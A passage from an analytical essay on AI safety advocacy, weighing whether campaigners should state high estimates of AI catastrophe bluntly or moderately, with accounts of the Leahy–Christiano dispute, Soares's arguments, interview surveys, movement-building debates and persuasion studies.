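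Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed nothing. The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). They will be able to bring a bill to a vote, but Trump can veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans.

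## The dispute over whether to state high risk estimates

Anyone who asks Congress to restrain an industry has to explain how dangerous its product is. For years, the mainstream framing of AI risk omitted this explanation. Since 2023, people who share the same fears about AI have argued in public about whether the omission was dishonest and whether it worked.

### What early advocates believed

An advocate could understate how soon dangerous AI will arrive, how likely it is to end in disaster, or how drastic a response it requires. The evidence of understatement is weakest for dates. Alexander's 2015 essay on Slate Star Codex noted that Bostrom and Muehlhauser expected human-level AI later than surveyed researchers did. In a table of predictions that Alexander consulted, the latest date came from Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI risk at Bostrom's institute. Nothing suggests that these three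 published late dates to seem moderate.

A person can expect advanced AI to arrive late and still expect it to be fatal, so their timeline doesn't show how likely they thought that outcome was. Some signers of the 2015 letter, such as Hawking and Yudkowsky, had made alarming public statements elsewhere. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time*, as quoted by Transformer, that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects "every single member of the human species" to die shortly afterwards. By contrast, the letter's mild tone matched Bengio's opinion at the time.

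The understatement was therefore mostly in the documents. Someone who read only the open letter would have underestimated how frightened its organisers were, and Tegmark's wish to move the conversation "from worrying to working" suggests that he didn't mind.

Advocates may also have been quiet about the risks of their own campaign. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics at the consultancy Bismarck Analysis, recalls asking two leaders of the movement in 2013, one of them the head of MIRI, whether warning people about powerful AI might inspire them to build it. According to Landau-Taylor, both agreed that this was entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk. This is one critic's memory of a conversation twelve years earlier, but if it is accurate, the leaders acknowledged privately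 a danger that the later letters never mentioned.

The best evidence that people concealed their fears comes from the companies. In 2026, Coxon claimed that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private, and colleagues who still worked there supported the claim.

### Whether leaving things out is lying

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, published in October 2023 by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, made the moral case against understatement. Leahy and Alfour (2023) wrote that they kept hearing people in AI safety argue that stopping progress towards human-level AI would be best but was infeasible. These people concluded that they should ask for something feasible and avoid mentioning that they favoured a stop, because officials would take the feasible request less seriously if it came with an extreme opinion. Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding beliefs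 "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the intention.

Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to test its models as they grow and to hold back if its safeguards can't handle the dangers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's organisation, presented these policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour claimed that many people who endorsed the policies privately thought a saner world would stop altogether, and that not stopping carried more than a 10% chance of killing everyone. They called Christiano "the loudest silence".

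Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if people could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, and he usually added that this would be costly and politically hard. His estimates were public. That same month, a campaign group called Control AI, whose director also worked at Conjecture, was sending a truck around London's Parliament Square with a video of Christiano giving a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover and a 50% chance of doom overall. Eric Neyman, a colleague of Christiano's, thought the truck was an attack on him, while another commenter thought it used him as a credible source.

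The real disagreement was about policy. Ryan Greenblatt, who disclosed that he was friendly with many of the people under attack, doubted that they held the beliefs Leahy and Alfour attributed to them. He put the chance of doom at about 35%, warning that he hadn't thought hard about the number, but he expected well-run scaling policies required by a regulator to bring it below 5%. Someone who believes this can sincerely recommend such policies. He also thought "a pause" was too vague for people to secretly favour. It could mean pausing only the training of larger models, which might achieve little, or shutting down most chip production, which might achieve a lot but would be extremely hard to arrange. He conceded that ARC should have noted that its conclusion was not obvious.

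On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay appeared under the names Leahy and Gabe, a reader compared the situation to a campaign for a higher minimum wage. In the reader's view, someone who would like $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't deny preferring $20.

That seems the right test. By this standard, a researcher who signed FLI's letter in 2015 and kept quiet about a high estimate did nothing dishonest, provided they answered truthfully when asked. A lobbyist who privately wants a halt but tells a senator that only extremists want one is deceiving the senator. Leahy and Alfour said they had met many people who behaved like the lobbyist, but they accused only Christiano by name, and the accusation is a poor description of him.

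Their critics also objected to the word "lying". Neyman argued that accusing people of bad faith makes discussion impossible, because one can no longer take anything they say at face value. A sequel, *on lies and liars*, criticized readers who insisted that a lie of omission is not a lie. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a published conversation, a participant who had once largely shared Leahy and Alfour's opinion agreed that people who hide their beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest. But "lying" and "cowardice" felt wrong to her, and moving to Washington had made her more sympathetic to people who work with the government.

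Leahy and Alfour said that one should be honest even if one thinks it raises the chance of doom. Accepting or rejecting that moral claim does not commit someone to a view on whether bluntness wins or loses votes.

### Whether understatement fails

Leahy and Alfour also thought the tactic didn't work. When they asked politicians and investors to support a halt, they heard that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them, and companies used the community's apparent acceptance of further scaling against them. They wrote that people who feel constrained by the Overton window are themselves part of what creates it, but admitted that the first person to speak up suffers for it. This matches the threshold model of crowd behavior, in which each person acts only once enough others have. It explains why they wanted ARC and Open Philanthropy to announce jointly that progress should stop, and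 the companies' safety teams to follow.

One commenter answered that campaigners owed more to the tactful insiders than they realised. The commenter argued that the heads of three leading AI companies had publicly acknowledged the danger thanks to people who had stayed on good terms with the industry, and that campaigners quoted these statements constantly. If Meta and Nvidia had led the field instead, the commenter said, their leaders would have dismissed the danger as science fiction. Another commenter doubted that the insiders deserved the credit, since many eminent researchers seem to have changed their minds only when they saw what the models could do.

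*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), by MIRI's president, Nate Soares, gives the fullest argument that bluntness works. He thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker, so if people mention extinction as though it were embarrassing, others will treat it that way. He described a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning they gave was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and included superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years.

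Soares's main example of failure was SB 1047. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. He noticed that Ted Cruz and JD Vance discussed AI regulation as a threat to American competitiveness and a gift to established companies, and concluded that politicians had not understood that the bill was about extinction. He thought it looked "fishy" for the drafters to ask for annual reports if they really believed that everyone might die.

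People infer how worried someone is from how much they ask for, so someone who puts the risk at 50% but asks only for paperwork seems no more worried than someone who puts it at 1%. Soares understated the bill's demands, though, which went well beyond reports. A friend of his who had helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares admitted that the veto was consistent with both explanations.

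His better evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he and Yudkowsky published in September 2025. Before publication they asked seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People with only a remote connection to the two men also responded well, including Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and the geneticist George Church. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window, but added that what works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

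Soares acknowledged that most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would do so in public. Endorsers may also think only that the subject deserves discussion, as several of the friendlier respondents did. The book showed that eminent people outside AI were willing to be publicly associated with a very blunt claim. It had less success with the legislators whom Soares most wanted to persuade, and the official at the dinner was speaking privately.

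After the book came out, both admirers and critics relied heavily on its title to make their case. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (Chilson, 2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, called the book's thesis an extraordinary claim and complained that the book supported it with thought experiments instead of extraordinary evidence. The book and its tour won attention on the left. In February 2026, Soares and Yudkowsky hosted Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. The following month, Soares spoke at a protest outside AI companies' offices in San Francisco.

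Amodei's essays are a harder test of Soares's theory. They were alarming and ended with a request for a law with real force, yet Sacks still saw them as an attempt at regulatory capture. An alarming message evidently doesn't remove that suspicion, at least when it comes from someone who runs an AI company.

### The case for moderation

Soares's opponents can cite California, where the governor who vetoed SB 1047 later signed SB 53, a less demanding bill. An official with limited patience may also remember the most outlandish thing an adviser said and forget the rest. This harm is hard to measure because officials seldom explain why they stopped talking to an adviser.

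However, the SB 53 example doesn't quite address his argument. He recommended both plain words about extinction and stronger rules. A bill could combine plain words with light requirements, but nobody has tried that in California.

Advocates of moderation also have an intellectual reason for caution, since nobody knows the probability of doom. Landau-Taylor argues that people who state a prediction as a probability distribution still have to give reasons for it. He was writing about when human-level AI will arrive, but the point applies equally to p(doom). Greenblatt's remark about his own 35% shows how casually even a careful researcher may produce such a figure.

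Suppose someone finds three accounts of the problem equally plausible, and the accounts imply risks of 1%, 10% and 70%. Their overall estimate is the average, 27%. Stating that figure suggests a precision they don't have, and a reporter will print it as if it had been measured. But giving no figure in a letter about beneficial research suggests a risk close to 1%. Since uncertainty is a good reason to withhold a precise number but a poor reason to sound calm, they could instead say that they don't know, that the risk might be very low or very high, and that they find this frightening.

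Stating the danger bluntly can also lead to false confidence about the remedy. Greenblatt distinguishes between pausing training and pausing chip production, for example, but that distinction takes too long to explain in a slogan. Leahy and Alfour would presumably answer that the first step is to say that something has to stop.

### Seventeen insiders on the movement's mistakes

Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean of the research organisation FAR.AI interviewed 17 people who work on AI safety and asked what big mistakes the community had made. He found no consensus (*Big Picture AI Safety*, 2024).

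The most common complaint, from nine people, was too much reliance on abstract arguments such as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, and too little on experiments. Eight thought the community was too insular. Six thought it communicated badly with the wider world, but they wanted opposite changes. Four said that some voices pushed views that were too extreme or too weird. Examples included Yudkowsky's certainty and PauseAI's protests. David Krueger thought people were too afraid of sensational language. He said phrases like "AI might take over" get attention and express the concern clearly.

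Evan Hubinger criticised Conjecture for opposing sensible proposals, such as responsible scaling policies, as insufficient. Less than three years later he publicly backed Coxon's warning. The two positions are compatible because someone can describe the danger bluntly and still support moderate remedies, so "blunt" and "moderate" don't describe fixed camps.

The interviewees contradicted one another on other subjects too:

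- Three thought that calling for a pause was a mistake, and one supported a pause.
- Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because releasing ChatGPT got policymakers interested.
- Ajeya Cotra thought that some researchers, including those at MIRI, kept too many results secret. Adam Gleave agreed that many groups should be more open, but also counted creating hype about AI among the community's big mistakes, and hype is one of the things the secrecy was meant to prevent.

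McLean warned against reading the counts as votes, because if four people made a complaint, the other thirteen may not have discussed it. He chose interviewees partly for the diversity of their opinions, and all of them took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Several criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to be interviewed. Even so, the interviews make it hard to speak of a single strategy for the AI safety movement, because senior people with good reason to have thought about it disagreed over whether the movement had been too outspoken or too quiet.

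Three of them said that the community had wrongly given up on the public and the government. Holly Elmore, who later led PauseAI's American branch, condemned the hope of solving the problem through "elite shady back-room deals". Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the movement's habit of collecting money, influence and secrets gave outsiders good reason to distrust it. He wanted it to earn legitimacy by explaining the risks openly.

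### Whether to build a popular movement

Two weeks before Soares and Yudkowsky's book came out, Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that going to the public would make matters worse.

Useful AI policies keep changing, so a movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed amount of computing power, would soon have been demanding something unworkable. Specialists can drop a proposal when the technology moves on, but people who have marched for it feel betrayed when it is dropped. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, whereas AI campaigners have no such measure because nobody can observe the probability of extinction going down.

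He also expected that the movement would have to draw on anger about jobs, data centres and big technology companies to attract large numbers of people, and that these grievances would soon crowd out concern about loss of control.

Leicht's most original argument was that a visible, well-funded movement might devalue support that already exists by making it seem inauthentic. When the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws, senators believed that the opposition came from ordinary people. If donors worried about AI had been organising that opposition, the ban's supporters could have called it fake. Such a movement could also damage the experts' credibility. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can make moderates look reasonable, but only if the public can tell the two apart, and in AI safety the same few donors may be paying for both. Leicht preferred narrow groups with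 a constituency of their own, such as Encode, a youth organisation that had paired AI policy with laws against child sexual abuse material.

The point about shifting policies has since weakened. Leicht wrote that the movement had no goal as simple and ambitious as British campaigners' goal of leaving the European Union. Within two months, FLI proposed such a goal, a ban on superintelligence, which won't go out of date when the next model appears.

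In April 2026, according to Transformer, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally, but opponents could still use it against people who had only written policy briefs, as those worried about guilt by association had feared.

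Transformer's article, *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that frightened people need something legitimate to do, and that organised politics provides it. Climate campaigners have described their subject as a matter of survival for decades, without the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such language reliably radicalised people. The real gap, on this view, was between the extent of public discontent and the size of the movement. An NBC News poll found that American voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, yet the San Francisco protest where Soares spoke drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

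The article proposed starting with worries people already have, about work, children, surveillance and data centres. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, said that when people care about these issues, it "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet". He warned that Congress would legislate on AI one way or another, and that the groups that took part would shape the law. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on AI, said that existential risk was his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination."

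Sherman's own career illustrates the risk. The Center for AI Safety hired him to direct its public engagement and parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording.

Leicht and Transformer both expect a mass movement to talk mainly about jobs and children. They disagree about what would happen if a legislator offered such a coalition a good child safety bill with nothing in it about loss of control. Leicht expects the coalition to take the deal, while McCoy expects that people who stayed out of the coalition would get nothing either way.

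Leahy and Alfour's complaint also applies to this strategy. An organiser who fears extinction but talks to parents about chatbots is asking for what is feasible and saying little about that fear, much as FLI did with AI researchers in 2015. The charge would hold against a campaign that hid its main purpose from its own supporters, but not against Sherman, who says openly what worries him most.

Landau-Taylor thinks all these people are making the same mistake. He argues that persuading people that AI could destroy the world also persuades them that it is immensely powerful, and people want power. In his account, the movement convinced entrepreneurs of AI's power, which led them to found OpenAI, and it is now convincing governments. He predicts that a government that is convinced will fund AI research for military purposes, as he says America has done with every powerful new technology for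 a century. He also doubts that delay helps, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse and would handle superintelligence less competently in ten years than today. He would rather the effort went into repairing those institutions.

This is a serious objection to both blunt and mild warnings, and perhaps a greater one to blunt warnings, because they make AI sound more powerful. The part about delay is weaker. Landau-Taylor reports that people usually want more time because research on controlling AI lags behind research on strengthening it, but he then discusses only whether governments will improve. Technical knowledge accumulates even while institutions decay. His claim that there was no good reason to expect superintelligence soon has also become less plausible. The prediction about governments remains untested, because by late 2026 the American government was letting the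 companies press ahead but had not accepted the warnings.

### Experiments on persuasion

Most of this dispute rests on anecdotes about dinners and vetoes. A few people have tried to measure what persuades.

Alexander ran an early test of persuasive essays about AI risk in September 2016, when he was trying to write one and wondered whether a better one already existed. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment*, he invited his readers to take part, especially those who thought the subject was stupid, and assigned them to one of two versions of the test by the first letter of their surnames. Participants read an essay and answered questions about it, with some given a placebo essay unrelated to AI. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that he removed the authors' names and that 67% of readers had no idea whose work they were reading. About 70% said they finished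 everything. The experiment measured participants' opinions but not whether they acted on them, and Alexander's readers were not typical of the public. However, the placebo gave him a baseline for comparing the essays, which some later studies have lacked.

One of these is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard. In March 2026 Soares spoke there about his book for 13 minutes. He then answered Kestin's questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey questions before and after the event. For the question about extinction, they were instructed to assume that AI companies went largely unimpeded.

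The average estimate rose by about six points, to 56.9%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. How much they moved depended on how much they already knew:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
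| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 20% of experts who moved down were two people, so the last row proves little. The rest of the pattern is more solid, and it fits Soares's claim that newcomers respond to plain speaking. But there was no control group, the speaker was one of the two authors, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a week. People who have just heard a lecture may also give the answer they think the lecturer wants.

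Kestin and Soares also asked people whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. This question is only slightly closer to measuring support for policy, since the statement doesn't propose a specific policy.

The message test of October 2025 gives the opposite impression. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 people. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times.

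Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Its best rank was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages, so it can't show that the ones about extinction failed to move anyone, or that the ones about jobs moved anyone enough to act. A theme can rank first and still prompt few calls to Congress. In separate focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the issue with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

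Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly by saying that people tend to avoid reminders of death. The ranking doesn't support that very well, because weapons of mass destruction also kill people and ranked higher. Their other explanation, that people respond to dangers they can connect with their own lives, fits more of the evidence. They accept that *The Day After*, the 1983 film about nuclear war, changed public opinion, and this explanation can account for that, because its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, so they had a practical interest in finding messages that work and no obvious reason to want extinction to rank low.

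Both studies can be right, because Soares spoke for an hour with people who had chosen to come, while participants in the message test hadn't sought out the topic and read only a sentence on each theme. A campaigner might reasonably talk about jobs on a poster and extinction in a senator's office. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk, which did make readers more worried, fall somewhere between these two settings. None of these researchers counted how many people signed petitions or made phone calls.

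Trippenbach and colleagues also did their fieldwork eleven months before Coxon resigned. His posts were about the gravest danger and offered no reassurance to parents or office workers, and public concern surged afterward. One difference is that the tested messages had no named source, while Coxon had given up his job and unvested shares before he wrote his posts.
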